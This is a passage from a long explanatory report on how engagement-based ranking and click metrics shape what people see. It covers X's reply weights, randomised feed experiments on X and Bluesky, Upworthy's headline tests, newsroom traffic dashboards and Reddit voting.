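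The admission is valuable because Bier had access to data that outside researchers lack and little reason to invent a fault in the product. It supports the mechanism that Epstein and colleagues could only suggest. The claim of a tenfold improvement is harder to accept. Bier didn't explain how X identified ragebait or what it compared, and a former executive has an interest in saying the problem is solved. The change also came almost two years after the study's data were collected, so it can't count against the findings.

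Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes a 13 July post in which Bier announced "a small tweak" to show people's posts more often to *mutuals* (users who follow each other). Bier said the ranking had lacked information about mutuals, and that the replies had come to feel like a battleground full of strangers.

Outsiders can check some of this against X's code. A release in January 2026 described a new ranking model based on Grok, xAI's language model, but heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reported that it left out the weights. A larger release in August included them, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot. Social Media Today's summary of a Business Insider analysis puts a reply at about 5 points and a copied link at about 20, and equates the copied link to 40 likes. A reply would then be worth about 10 likes,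 down from 27 in 2023. In the example with 100 actions, replies would account for 43% of the points instead of two-thirds.

The boost for friends is less clear. A blog post about the code, *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), describes it as 15 points added to the weight of a reply. That would raise the weight from 5 to 20, which is four times the ordinary weight, not fifteen. Bier may have been speaking loosely, or the blog may have misread the code. The difference could matter. In an invented case, a stranger posts a taunt that has a 6% chance of a reply from this user, and a friend asks a question that has a 1% chance. The table counts only the points for replies.

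| | Weight 5 for both | 15 added for friends | 15 times for friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's taunt | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Friend's question | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The taunt stays ahead if the boost adds 15 points, and falls behind if the boost multiplies the weight by 15. The taunt's score does not fall in either case. The change works by moving friends' posts above it, so it should help most when a user's friends post often. It would also lift friends' angry posts about politics.

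Facebook's 2018 formula also favoured comments between friends, but it still rewarded posts that started arguments. This is a reason to wait for data before treating X's problem as solved.

### Seven weeks on one feed or the other

A feed can contain more hostile or conservative posts without changing anybody's mind. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report a randomised experiment from the summer of 2023 that tested whether X's feed changes people's minds. X users could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of them and paid them to use it. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

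Before the experiment, about three-quarters of the participants used the ranked feed, X's default, and the rest used the chronological one. The experiment therefore measured both what happens when people start using the ranked feed and what happens when they stop. The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who began on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Switching to the ranked feed | Switching to the chronological feed |
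|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. The ranked feed made people somewhat more conservative on current issues, but returning to a chronological feed didn't undo this. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, though the sample was too small to be sure.

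Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. Participants in the Milli audit felt worse about their opponents after reading tweets from the ranked feed, but those feelings may not have lasted, or may have been too small to add up. A more targeted change did shift feelings towards the other party, by two points on a scale of 100. In that experiment, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, researchers moved hostile political posts up or down in X users' feeds during the 2024 campaign.

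To see what the ranking promoted, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts in both feeds from participants who installed an extension. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes and 722 comments, compared with 2,781 likes and 145 comments in the other feed. Both feeds had about five comments for every hundred likes, so the ranking was not selecting posts with an unusual number of comments relative to likes. This doesn't rule out the reply explanation, because X predicts whether a particular user will reply, and a post that infuriates that user may please everyone else.

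Entertainment accounts supplied 42% of posts in the chronological feed and 52% in the ranked one. The share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%, while the share from news organisations fell from 27% to 11%. The fall in news posts seems to count against the idea that such feeds mainly reward novelty, since news outlets exist to report new things. But the data can't properly test that idea, because the researchers classified posts by who wrote them and didn't measure how new or surprising they were, and an activist may be first with a story. The rise in activists' posts fits the idea that ranking favours controversy, though an activist's post need not be divisive.

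The ranking increased the chance of seeing conservative posts by about 20% and liberal posts by about 3%. For Democrats, conservative posts grew from 5.4% of political content to 9.3%, while for everyone else they grew from 52.4% to 54.2%. We would expect this pattern if X promoted conservative content to all users, and it could explain part of the party gap that Epstein and colleagues found a year later. But X also promoted activists from the user's own side, both to Democrats and to others, so the ranking wasn't only showing people more content from their opponents.

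Participants in the experiment who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who later turn the ranking off still follow those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is one reason Meta's users showed no change in attitudes when they lost their ranked feeds in 2020, since most had already used ranked feeds for years.

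The explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who change a default setting may also react differently to what the ranked feed shows. The researchers also measured these effects on only one platform, under one owner, in 2023.

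If the ranked feed does shape whom people follow, the chronological feed is a less neutral baseline than it looks. Many participants in the Milli audit had probably found some of the accounts they followed through Twitter's ranking, so the ranking had already influenced their "newest tweets". The audit's figures would then understate how much hostility the ranking had added over the years.

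## A Bluesky experiment with three ranking rules

The researchers who studied X couldn't change one part of its ranking to see what happened. Researchers can do this on Bluesky, a smaller platform that looks much like X, because it publishes every public post as it appears and lets anyone write a ranking program and offer it to users as a feed. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), Brady, Doyle and colleagues built three feeds and randomly assigned them to about 2,000 American partisans around the 2024 presidential election.

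The researchers wrote the ranking code themselves, so they avoided a problem with the 2020 experiment, in which Facebook changed its algorithm during the study. They could also see everything people posted on Bluesky, which let them compare each feed with the platform as a whole.

The study is a *registered report*, a format in which referees review the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before the researchers collect their data, and a journal that accepts the plan commits to publishing the results however they turn out. This prevents researchers from quietly dropping a failed prediction, which matters here because an important prediction failed.

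Brady and colleagues originally planned to recruit people who were new to Bluesky and give them anonymous accounts. Referees objected that such participants would have no friends there and little reason to use the platform, so the researchers recruited existing users instead. Participants agreed to keep their assigned feed as the default for eight weeks, log in twice a day and answer a weekly survey. They didn't learn how their feed worked until the end. Of the 2,000 who enrolled, 1,834 opened the feeds at least once and 1,475 took part for long enough to count.

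### How the feeds chose posts

The chronological feed drew on the general stream of posts on Bluesky. The chronological feeds in the X studies contained only posts from accounts each participant followed, so the results aren't directly comparable.

The engagement feed drew on the posts with the most engagement across Bluesky over the past day and week. A program turned the text of each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts on similar topics, and picked the popular posts closest to those the user had liked. Someone who liked posts about sourdough would tend to get the week's most popular posts about baking. The researchers modelled the feed on Twitter's published code, but their description includes no special weight for replies, so the experiment doesn't test whether angry replies drive X's feed.

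The third feed used a rule called *diversified extremity*. It began with the same popular posts and re-sorted the political ones. Political posts moved down if they were probably toxic or if their author had posted more than five times in 24 hours, and up if they were probably constructive. Other posts stayed in order of predicted engagement.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to identify political posts and Google's Perspective API for the other labels. Perspective estimates the probability that a human rater would apply a given label to a comment. A toxic comment is rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion, and a constructive one makes specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect. Swearing can mislead such a tool. The researchers' own examples of posts labelled toxic include an expletive-filled celebration of a graphics program becoming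 easier to use. The third rule would have left that post alone because it isn't political, but it would still count towards a feed's toxicity.

Brady and colleagues first called their rule "representative diversification". A referee pointed out that a random selection of posts would be more representative. The researchers replied that this would draw less engagement and platforms would be unlikely to adopt it, but they changed the name.

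### Re-ranking 250 posts

A pilot in May 2024 shows how gentle such a rule can be. The researchers collected 160,046 posts from one week as a baseline, and 5,117 posts from a feed of the most-liked ones. They ranked the popular posts by likes alone, then ranked them again with this formula:

**score = log(likes) × (0.965 × toxic + 1.02 × constructive) ÷ (toxic + constructive)**

Here "toxic" and "constructive" stand for the two probabilities, and the logarithm keeps a few very popular posts from dominating. The pilot did not penalize frequent posters.

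For example, an insult aimed at a senator would score 6.71 if it had 1,000 likes, a toxic probability of 0.8 and a constructive probability of 0.1. An explanation of a housing bill with 800 likes, a toxic probability of 0.1 and a constructive probability of 0.7 would score 6.77 and rank higher. With fewer than about 750 likes, it would rank below the insult. The rule lowers the scores of toxic posts only modestly, so a toxic post can still rank above a constructive one if it is popular enough.

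| Posts | Toxic | Constructive |
|---|---|---|
| All posts in the baseline | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| The 250 most liked | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| The top 250 after re-ranking | 2.8% | 2.0% |

Ranking by likes raised the share of toxic posts by about half, and the new formula brought it back to roughly the baseline. However, in a list of 250 posts, 4.3% is about 11 toxic posts and 2.8% is 7. The pilot showed that the formula could work, but a different week could easily have given different numbers.

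### More politics and more outrage

The full experiment collected about 20 million posts. Nearly a quarter of the posts on Bluesky contained political language and 6% were toxic, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from the business school where Brady works. The pilot's toxicity figure may have been lower because it counted a post as toxic only if the probability of toxicity was above 0.7.

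Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed had roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight reports that the engagement feed had 57.3% more political posts after the election, so the nearly 80% figure probably describes moral outrage. If 25 of every 100 posts in the chronological feed were political, 57.3% more would be about 39.

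The supply of posts was changing at the same time. Activity on Bluesky grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024, and Brady and colleagues found that newcomers expressed somewhat more moral outrage than established users, though no more toxicity. This change affected all three feeds, so it can't explain the gap between them. Because the researchers assigned the feeds at random, the gap is strong evidence that ranking by engagement itself promotes political and outraged posts. The study didn't measure novelty or surprise, so it doesn't show whether ranking by engagement also favours novel posts.

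The researchers also tried to find out which part of the ranking was responsible. Toxicity peaked at 15.8% among posts from accounts the user didn't follow, compared with 10.0% among posts from accounts they did. They concluded that popularity across the platform promoted toxic political posts more than a user's own history did. But users chose which accounts to follow, and they may have avoided unpleasant people. Strangers' posts would then be more toxic under any ranking rule, and the same gap did appear in all three feeds.

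### What the third rule changed

The third feed showed less toxic, moralised, negative and political content than the engagement feed, both before and after the election. A referee objected to making this a main result, because a rule that penalises toxic posts will obviously show fewer of them. Brady and colleagues replied that moral and emotional posts, such as shame-filled apologies and calls to collective action, need not be toxic. That answers the objection for moral content, but the drop in toxic posts shows little more than that the program worked as designed.

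Brady told Kellogg Insight that the rule involved no "top-down decision about content itself" and only reduced the influence of extreme users. But the rule also penalized toxicity, which is hard to reconcile with that description. Because the rule made three changes at once, the experiment can't show whether limiting the most frequent posters would have been enough on its own.

The third feed still contained more moral and emotional content than Bluesky as a whole. The chronological feed came closest to Bluesky's overall mix, as expected, because it was drawn from the general stream.

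The third feed's rule promoted constructive posts, but the feed showed slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed did, the reverse of the pilot's result. Brady and colleagues found two likely reasons. First, the engagement feed promoted moral outrage, and about 10% of constructive posts also expressed it, for example by ending a reasoned argument about abortion policy with a condemnation of politicians. Second, the rule penalised very frequent posters, who on average wrote more constructive posts than other people as well as more toxic ones. The penalty therefore removed some of the careful political commentary that the rule was meant to promote.

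The classifier the researchers built for *intergroup* content, which concerns social groups such as parties or nationalities, was also unreliable. When two of them checked it by hand after the experiment, it was right only 62% of the time, below their minimum of 70%. They replaced it with a prompted language model that was right 80% of the time. That figure may be optimistic, because the prompt included examples from the hand-labelled posts that the researchers then used to test it. The engagement feed appeared to promote intergroup content more under the new labels than under the old ones. The researchers' classifiers for moral and emotional content passed the check, at 82% and 76%.

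### Learning what is normal

People judge what is normal by what they see others do. If a feed overrepresents furious posts, its users might conclude that most people are furious and that fury is acceptable. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments that tested this with 7,295 participants in a simulated social media environment. Engagement-based ranking filled the feeds with political posts that were moral, emotional and favourable to the participant's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such content, and this overestimate was linked to stronger intentions to post more of it.

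The simulations also included a *bridging* algorithm, which favours posts that appeal across political divides. It reduced this content but made participants underestimate how common some of it was.

To measure errors in participants' beliefs about how common something was on Bluesky, the researchers subtracted its actual share of posts from each participant's guess. They couldn't measure acceptability by counting posts, and a referee pointed out that without a true value, a change in belief could be a correction rather than an error. The researchers therefore asked participants how appropriate they themselves found toxic political posts, on a scale from −50 to 50, and how appropriate they thought others found them. If the average participant's own answer is −20 and someone guesses that others would say −10, that person overestimates acceptance by 10 points.

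Contrary to Brady and colleagues' prediction, the engagement feed did not make toxic posts seem more common or more acceptable. Before the election, its users estimated the share of toxic posts to be 3.8 percentage points lower than users of the chronological feed did, but after the election the difference was no longer significant. They also rated others' acceptance of toxic posts about 5 points lower, both before and after the election.

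Brady's explanation, given to Kellogg Insight, is that toxic posts often provoke arguments, and users who see many people attacking a rude post may infer that their network disapproves of rudeness. This is plausible, but Brady offered it after seeing the results, and the experiment didn't vary how much criticism people saw. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how *inappropriate* others found toxic posts, but the study's figures show the opposite.

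The researchers say the engagement feed made people less accurate about norms. This is true for acceptability, but the effect was slight. In an analysis that adjusts for how often people logged in, users of the chronological feed overestimated others' acceptance by about 2 points before the election, and users of the engagement feed underestimated it by about 3. The engagement feed seems to have made people more accurate about the share of toxic posts. In the same kind of analysis, chronological users overestimated that share by about 33 percentage points and engagement users by about 29, so the difference between feeds was small compared with either group's error.

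Before the election, the third feed raised people's estimates of how much others accepted toxic posts by 3.4 points relative to the engagement feed. This made their estimates more accurate, but a platform that wants both accurate beliefs and more civil behaviour may find that the two goals conflict.

One prediction about perceptions did hold. Users of the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election. Their own positions on six issues, including abortion and gun control, didn't differ detectably from those of other participants. A referee had warned of this, noting that an earlier experiment with more than 17,000 people found changes in partisan hostility of only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. With about 500 people per feed, this study could easily have missed effects that small. Bluesky also leans left, so the third rule still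 needs a test on a platform where both parties are well represented.

Statistical choices can also affect the results more when differences are only a few points. The researchers originally planned to exclude anyone who was inactive for more than a quarter of the study, but with the editor's approval they accepted people who were active in five of the eight weeks. The dropout rate was about 22% for the chronological feed, 20% for the engagement feed and 17% for the third feed. Those differences could be due to chance, and the main conclusions held when the researchers relaxed the exclusion rules further. As planned, they also filled in missing answers with the average for the participant's feed, which can make each group look more uniform than it is.

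A referee also questioned the number of statistical tests, since testing many outcomes makes some more likely to look significant by chance. Brady and colleagues corrected for this only in their exploratory analyses. They argued that they had predicted the direction of the main results in advance and would judge them by the pattern across outcomes. This defence is reasonable for the findings on outrage and political content, where the effects were large and mostly in the same direction, but weaker for the findings on norms, where the effects were small and in different directions.

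### Few people did the selecting

Participants with the engagement feed saw more divisive posts but were not significantly more likely to like, share or write such posts. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with them, so the engagement that raised them in the ranking must have come mostly from other people on Bluesky. The ranking program then showed the posts to everyone. Germano and colleagues' model assumes a similar imbalance, in which a committed minority supplies most of the highlights.

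The evidence that behaviour stayed the same is weak, however. In response to a referee, Brady and colleagues calculated that, for most types of content, the study could rule out only falls in engagement of roughly 50% to 70% or more, and rises of 100% to 175% or more. If the engagement feed had made people 50% more likely to like a moralised post, the study might not have detected it. A supplementary analysis did find that users of the engagement feed engaged slightly more with intergroup content and less with toxic content than users of the chronological feed.

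After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Brady told Northwestern University that this challenges the common assumption that less toxic feeds must be less enjoyable. The survey supports that, at least for people who had already chosen Bluesky.

Platforms also need people to come back, and the number of weekly logins didn't differ between the feeds. The researchers took this as a sign that reducing divisive content needn't reduce activity. But the instructions required everyone to log in twice a day, so participants who found a feed boring had little freedom to log in less often. Eight weeks is also a short time to test this, since the results of Facebook's and YouTube's own tests of quality measures changed direction over months or years.

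## Headline tests at Upworthy and click counts in newsrooms

On news sites, people still make many of the choices that a program makes on Bluesky or X, and they usually know their subject well. At Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 to bring "stuff that matters" to large audiences, skilled editors let readers' clicks guide their choices, and the case is unusually well documented.

### Choosing a headline by experiment

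Upworthy's staff looked for material online that they found meaningful and thought could reach more people with better promotion. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The most promising ones went into a randomised test on Upworthy's site, where each visitor saw one of several *packages*, which combined a headline with a picture. The software counted how many visitors clicked on each package.

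In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the results of 32,487 such tests, run between January 2013 and April 2015. The tests covered 150,817 packages, and an average of about 3,600 visitors saw each package.

Editors followed the results on a dashboard and decided when to stop a test. If they disliked the outcome, they could start again with new packages, and they sometimes published a package other than the most clicked one. Besides views and clicks, the dashboard had a column called "significance", which compared a package's clicks with those of earlier packages on the same pages. This measure had little to do with statistical significance, and engineers kept changing its formula.

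By the end of 2013, people were sharing Upworthy's articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream US media combined, and other publishers were copying its headlines. Co-founder Peter Koechley apologised in 2015, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". In 2016, Facebook changed its ranking to show fewer headlines in this style.

According to Matias (2024), about 22% of the archive's tests, run from June 2013 to January 2014, may not have assigned visitors at random. The likely cause was a fault in the system that stored copies of pages during busy periods, which seems to have served one package to everyone for a while and then switched to the next. Matias and the archive's other creators alerted seven teams that had published causal research using the archive. The teams repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests, and none of their findings changed materially.

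### What a negative word is worth

In the registered report *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used the archive to study emotional wording. After filtering, they had 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines. They counted the positive and negative words in each headline using a standard word list.

Visitors clicked on a headline 1.39% of the time on average. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise a click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%, or about 320 extra clicks per million visitors.

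Random assignment rules out a headline winning because it had a friendlier audience. But Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than individual words. In one test that Robertson and colleagues print, a headline asking readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a click rate of 0.92%, while one asking people who support the troops to give them 12 minutes had 0.21%. The first headline is more negative, but it is also far clearer about the story's content. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) makes the similar point that tests of Upworthy headlines that ask a question measure the effect of the whole headline. The 2.3% is therefore an average difference between headlines with more and fewer negative words, and some of it may come from other features that tend to change with those words.

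Robertson and colleagues also looked at four emotions. The table shows how the odds of a click changed when the proportion of words linked to each emotion rose by one standard deviation.

| Emotion | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| Sadness | +0.7% |
| Anger | No clear effect |
| Fear | −0.7% |
| Joy | −0.9% |

The researchers had expected anger and fear to attract clicks, because both are often associated with more sharing on social media. They attribute the different result to clicking being private. People may share an angry article partly to show others where they stand, but nobody sees what they click on. Headlines with moral words also got fewer clicks at Upworthy, although such words are associated with more retweets on Twitter. An editor who follows clicks may therefore come to favor different content from one who follows shares.

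The analysis supports the idea that negative headlines attract readers, but negative headlines are not always divisive. A headline about a dying child, for example, is sad but sets no group against another. The effect of negative words was strongest for stories about government and the economy, where bad news and partisan conflict often go together, but Robertson and colleagues did not measure attacks on opponents.

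The result doesn't depend on one team's choices. According to LMU's *A new take on an old adage*, two groups used the same archive, got almost identical results, and submitted their papers to the same journal in the same week. They then decided to merge the papers. A separate registered report, *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023), also found that negative emotion words helped headlines. But all of these researchers used Upworthy's tests, so their agreement is little evidence about readers elsewhere.

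### Small advantages over many tests

An advantage of 2.3% is very hard to detect in a single test. Suppose 3,600 visitors see a neutral headline and another 3,600 see a version with one negative word. At Upworthy's average click rate, the neutral headline should get about 50 clicks and the negative one about 51. Chance typically moves the gap by about ten clicks in either direction, so the negative version will win only about 55% of the time.

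Over 1,000 such tests, an editor who always picks the winner will publish about 550 negative headlines and 450 neutral ones. The imbalance grows if writers imitate the winners. Suppose half of all drafts are negative at first, each test pairs two drafts at random, and each new batch of drafts has the same mix as the last batch of winners. The share of negative headlines will rise to 52% after one round and 72% after ten, even if every writer and editor prefers cheerful ones.

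This example doesn't describe what happened at Upworthy, and it leaves out everything else writers care about. Positive words remained slightly more common than negative ones in the headlines Robertson and colleagues studied, at 2.83% of all words against 2.62%. Upworthy presented itself as a positive outlet, and its writers may have resisted the pressure to use negative words. The evidence for this pressure is therefore better than the evidence that it changed the headlines.

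Readers also seem to have tired of the style. Click rates were lower for stories published later, which Robertson and colleagues take as a sign that Upworthy's methods worked best while they were new. But the site's layout also changed over the period, and its audience may have changed too.

Tests at other publishers suggest that wording matters only modestly. Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde (2021), in *Anticipating Attention*, analysed 140,918 headline tests from 293 news domains that used software from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers. The median winning headline had a click rate 23% above the average for its test, far more than one negative word would produce, although the researchers had left out tests without a clear winner. They scored headlines for many features, including surprise and conflict, and found only weak links overall between these features and success.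 They concluded that readers' habits and the setting in which a headline appears matter more.

Some testing rules leave more to chance than others. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) describes the system at *The Washington Post*, which picks a winning headline once the test reaches 95% confidence. If it hasn't after 20 minutes, the headline with the highest click rate wins anyway. Most of these choices will be harmless, but over thousands of tests, a small preference among readers can still affect which headlines win.

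### How much to hold back

Upworthy was best known for "curiosity gap" headlines. One of its founders' first successes with the approach was the video "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family", which drew 17 million views under the new title "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The new title gives more detail about the family but leaves out how the child turned out.

Aubin Le Quéré and Matias used experiments from Upworthy's archive to study vague and concrete headlines. Headlines could lose clicks by being too vague or too concrete. In 51% of the tests they analysed, the headlines were concrete enough on average that a vaguer one should have got more clicks. In 9%, they were vague enough that a more concrete one should have done better. Concreteness made no clear difference in the remaining 40%.

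The effects were largest at the extremes. For the vaguest set of headlines, the model predicts a click rate of 0.86% for a vaguer headline and 0.91% for a more concrete one. For the most concrete set, it predicts 1.17% for the vaguer headline and 1.06% for the more concrete one. An Upworthy editor who followed the clicks would therefore have had reason to choose the vaguer headline more often than the more concrete one.

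Upworthy's visitors had already come to a site famous for such headlines, and other readers may want something else. *The curiosity effect* (Scacco and Muddiman, 2019) reports a field test in which people on nine local newspaper websites favoured headlines that summarised the story. A local paper that copied Upworthy's style without testing it could have lost readers.

### Guessing the winner

Editors would need these tests less if they could predict which headline would win. Shulman and colleagues showed six pairs of headlines from *The Washington Post* to professional writers who had signed up for a webinar on effective writing, and asked which headline in each pair had won. The writers, nearly half of them current or former journalists, got 3.09 out of 6 right on average, no better than chance.

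Part of the difficulty may be that professionals read headlines differently from the public. Readers of both the *Post* and Upworthy clicked slightly more on headlines in simpler language. In a survey experiment, the public also preferred simple headlines, but the professional writers did not. The writers also remembered more of what they had read, which suggests they read every headline carefully. If so, professional experience may make it harder to see a headline as a hurried reader does. That gives editors a good reason to defer to the test, although deferring also means running whatever kind of headline happens to win.

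Language models vary in how well they predict which headline will get more clicks. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) tested models on 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines with clearly different click rates. When asked which headline it would click on, a small model picked the winner 53.7% of the time, and Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5.5 did so 72.1% of the time. After training on the clicks from earlier Upworthy tests, the small model reached 86.5%. When it had to pick the best of all the headlines in a test, about four on average, the trained model was right 46% of the time.

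Before training, the small model favoured headlines phrased as questions, although that phrasing lowered clicks. Jung and An describe this as a cue from what people say they prefer rather than what they do. Asking the model to play several readers may not help either. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) compared a panel of ten simulated readers with a single generic one on Upworthy headlines, and Jung and An report that the panel was worse at ranking them.

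A publisher could save time by using a model trained on readers' clicks to choose headlines before any reader sees them. But the model would presumably reproduce the audience's preference for bad news, along with any other patterns in the clicks.

*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses a language model to make headlines more attractive while a second program scores them for clickbait. The scoring program separated neutral headlines from clickbait almost perfectly, but the clickbait was artificial, generated by the same rules the program was trained to recognise. This result is weak evidence about headlines real writers produce, and it can't show whether readers would click on the rewritten headlines or feel misled by them.

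### Five headlines and a traffic chart

A headline test compares versions of one story, so it can change how a newspaper presents the city budget without affecting whether the paper covers it. Live traffic figures let editors compare different stories, and an editor who follows them may move the budget story off the homepage.

In *Beaten by Chartbeat?*, Lamot and Van Aelst (2019) tested how traffic figures influenced 136 political journalists in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The journalists imagined running their outlet's website and ranked five invented headlines by how prominently they would place them. Some saw a copy of a Chartbeat display with traffic to each story rising or falling, and others saw no figures.

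Four of the headlines were the same for everyone. The fifth was either hard news, about whether young people were finding jobs easily, or soft news, about whether a popular television show would return. Each had a positive and a negative version. The table shows the fifth headline's average position, from 1 (least prominent) to 5 (most prominent).

| Traffic shown for the story | Hard and soft news together | Soft news only |
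|---|---|---|
| Rising | 3.00 | 2.52 |
| No figures | 2.67 | 1.64 |
| Falling | 2.46 | 1.38 |

Overall, rising traffic moved a story up by a third of a place and falling traffic moved it down by a fifth of a place. Almost all of this effect came from the television story, which rose by nearly a full place when it was popular. The figures hardly affected the ranking of the story about jobs.

Lamot and Van Aelst suggest that journalists agree on the importance of hard news but are less sure what makes one entertainment story better than another, so they look to the audience for guidance. If this is right, expertise keeps a curator from following the audience mainly where it gives them a firm judgement of their own. But the television story also started near the bottom, so it had more room to rise. With only one topic of each kind, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

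The journalists also ranked negative versions higher than positive ones, even when reader traffic didn't favor them. Lamot and Van Aelst conclude that tone mattered more than traffic, but the two were almost equal on their measure of effect size, at 0.067 for tone and 0.063 for traffic. Whether the story was hard or soft news mattered far more, at 0.33.

Traffic seemed to make more difference to negative stories, which averaged 3.48 with rising figures and 2.50 with falling ones, than to positive stories, which stayed between 2.31 and 2.46, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With about 11 journalists for each combination of story, tone and traffic, the study could easily have missed a real effect or produced this pattern by chance. A real effect would be worrying, because traffic figures would be strengthening a bias the journalists already had.

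Neither years of experience nor how often journalists saw such data at work made a detectable difference to how they responded to the figures. They had nothing to gain from extra traffic in this exercise, so the result may understate how journalists respond when their bonuses depend on it. On the other hand, the chart may have hinted that they were supposed to use it.

Evidence from real homepages suggests that click counts have a wider influence. Lamot and Van Aelst cite a 2014 study by Bright and Nicholls, in which editors were less likely to remove the most-read articles from the homepage. The effect was about the same for hard and soft news, and it was larger at quality newspapers than at popular ones. Removing a story is a different decision from ranking it, but the finding suggests that click counts may affect editors' decisions about serious news too.

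### Why some newsrooms resist the numbers

Researchers who spent time in newsrooms found that the same software could have very different effects. For *The Traffic Factories*, Petre (2015) interviewed staff at *The New York Times* and at Gawker Media, a network of blogs. Both used the traffic-tracking software Chartbeat. Gawker displayed its most popular stories on a constantly updated screen called the Big Board, publicly ranked writers by traffic and paid bonuses based on how many visitors its sites attracted. At the *Times*, traffic numbers were neither prominent nor influential, and editors seemed to use them mostly to confirm decisions they had already made.

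The *Times* limited reporters' access to the figures, and its representatives had for years openly dismissed using them in editorial decisions. Petre found that once rankings are displayed on a newsroom wall, they can crowd out other ways of judging work, even when managers don't intend them to be the only standard. Keeping the figures out of sight may therefore work better than telling staff to ignore them. But the *Times* also had a long-established idea of what made a story important, and Petre's comparison can't show how much of the paper's resistance to the figures came from that idea.

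Gawker's writers found the traffic targets stressful, though some turned to the figures for reassurance after readers had abused them online. They mostly didn't think the targets limited their editorial freedom. This makes it harder for writers to notice a drift toward high-traffic stories, because they may still regard their choices as entirely their own.

Commercial pressure doesn't fully explain which journalists care about click counts. Angèle Christin, a communication researcher at Stanford, spent several years observing web journalists at one American and one French publication that used the same tracking software. French media receive heavy state subsidies, yet Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* reports that the French journalists cared more about clicks than the Americans did, because they saw clicks as a sign of their influence on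 public debate. The American editors felt responsible for their site's commercial success, but their writers treated traffic as a technical game that had little to do with their worth as journalists.

The comparison covers only one newsroom in each country, so the contrast may reflect those two publications more than national culture. Still, it suggests that the meaning journalists attach to a number affects how much it influences them. Upworthy's staff had built their whole method around clicks, and Gawker's had money and status at stake. The Belgian journalists had neither reason to follow the figures, but they used them anyway for the story they were probably least sure how to judge.

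These editors all had context about the news, but they knew much less about what their readers would click on, so they relied on click counts. More background on the news wouldn't have helped them with this, but a different metric might. Christin suggests measuring how long people spend on an article, which would at least stop rewarding headlines whose readers leave after one paragraph. But time spent can also mislead, as it does in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

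## Reddit votes cast without reading

On Reddit, readers do the job that editors did at Upworthy. The site is divided into thousands of *subreddits*, communities that are each devoted to a subject such as world news or advice. Members post links, pictures and questions, and other members vote them up or down. Most voters first see a post as a headline in a long list, and they can vote on it without opening it.

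### How votes order the page

Reddit's default ranking combines a post's age with its score, which is its upvotes minus its downvotes. *What Is Reddit?* gives the example of two posts with a score of 8, where the one that is 30 minutes old ranks above the one that is an hour old. A post therefore has to collect votes quickly to rank high, and a single vote matters most when there are few others. One upvote doubles the score of a post with one point but makes almost no difference to a post with 1,000.

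Subtracting downvotes makes this rule quite different from those at Facebook and X. A post with 500 upvotes and 480 downvotes scores 20, the same as a post with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. A formula that treated every vote as a sign of interest would put the disputed post far ahead. Reddit also offers a "controversial" order, which favours posts with many votes of both kinds, but few people seem to use it. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) recorded users' activity on the site. Users changed the order of posts on only 3% of the pages they loaded, and chose "controversial" in 2% of those cases.

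Reddit's default ranking works against posts that divide the people voting on them. It does less against posts that divide people outside the subreddit from those inside it, because members of a like-minded subreddit can all upvote an attack on outsiders.

### A year of votes and clicks

Glenski and colleagues recorded the clicks, page loads and votes of 309 Reddit users from August 2015 to July 2016, using a browser extension the users had installed. The users voted on 41,540 posts, 30,421 of them (73%) without first opening either the content or the comments.

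About 31% of participants looked at the post first for less than a fifth of their votes, while 17% did so for at least four-fifths. People who voted often were no more likely to skip the content than people who voted rarely. Most participants seldom voted, so a minority of readers was choosing what the rest would see. For about half of participants, votes made up less than 1% of their recorded actions.

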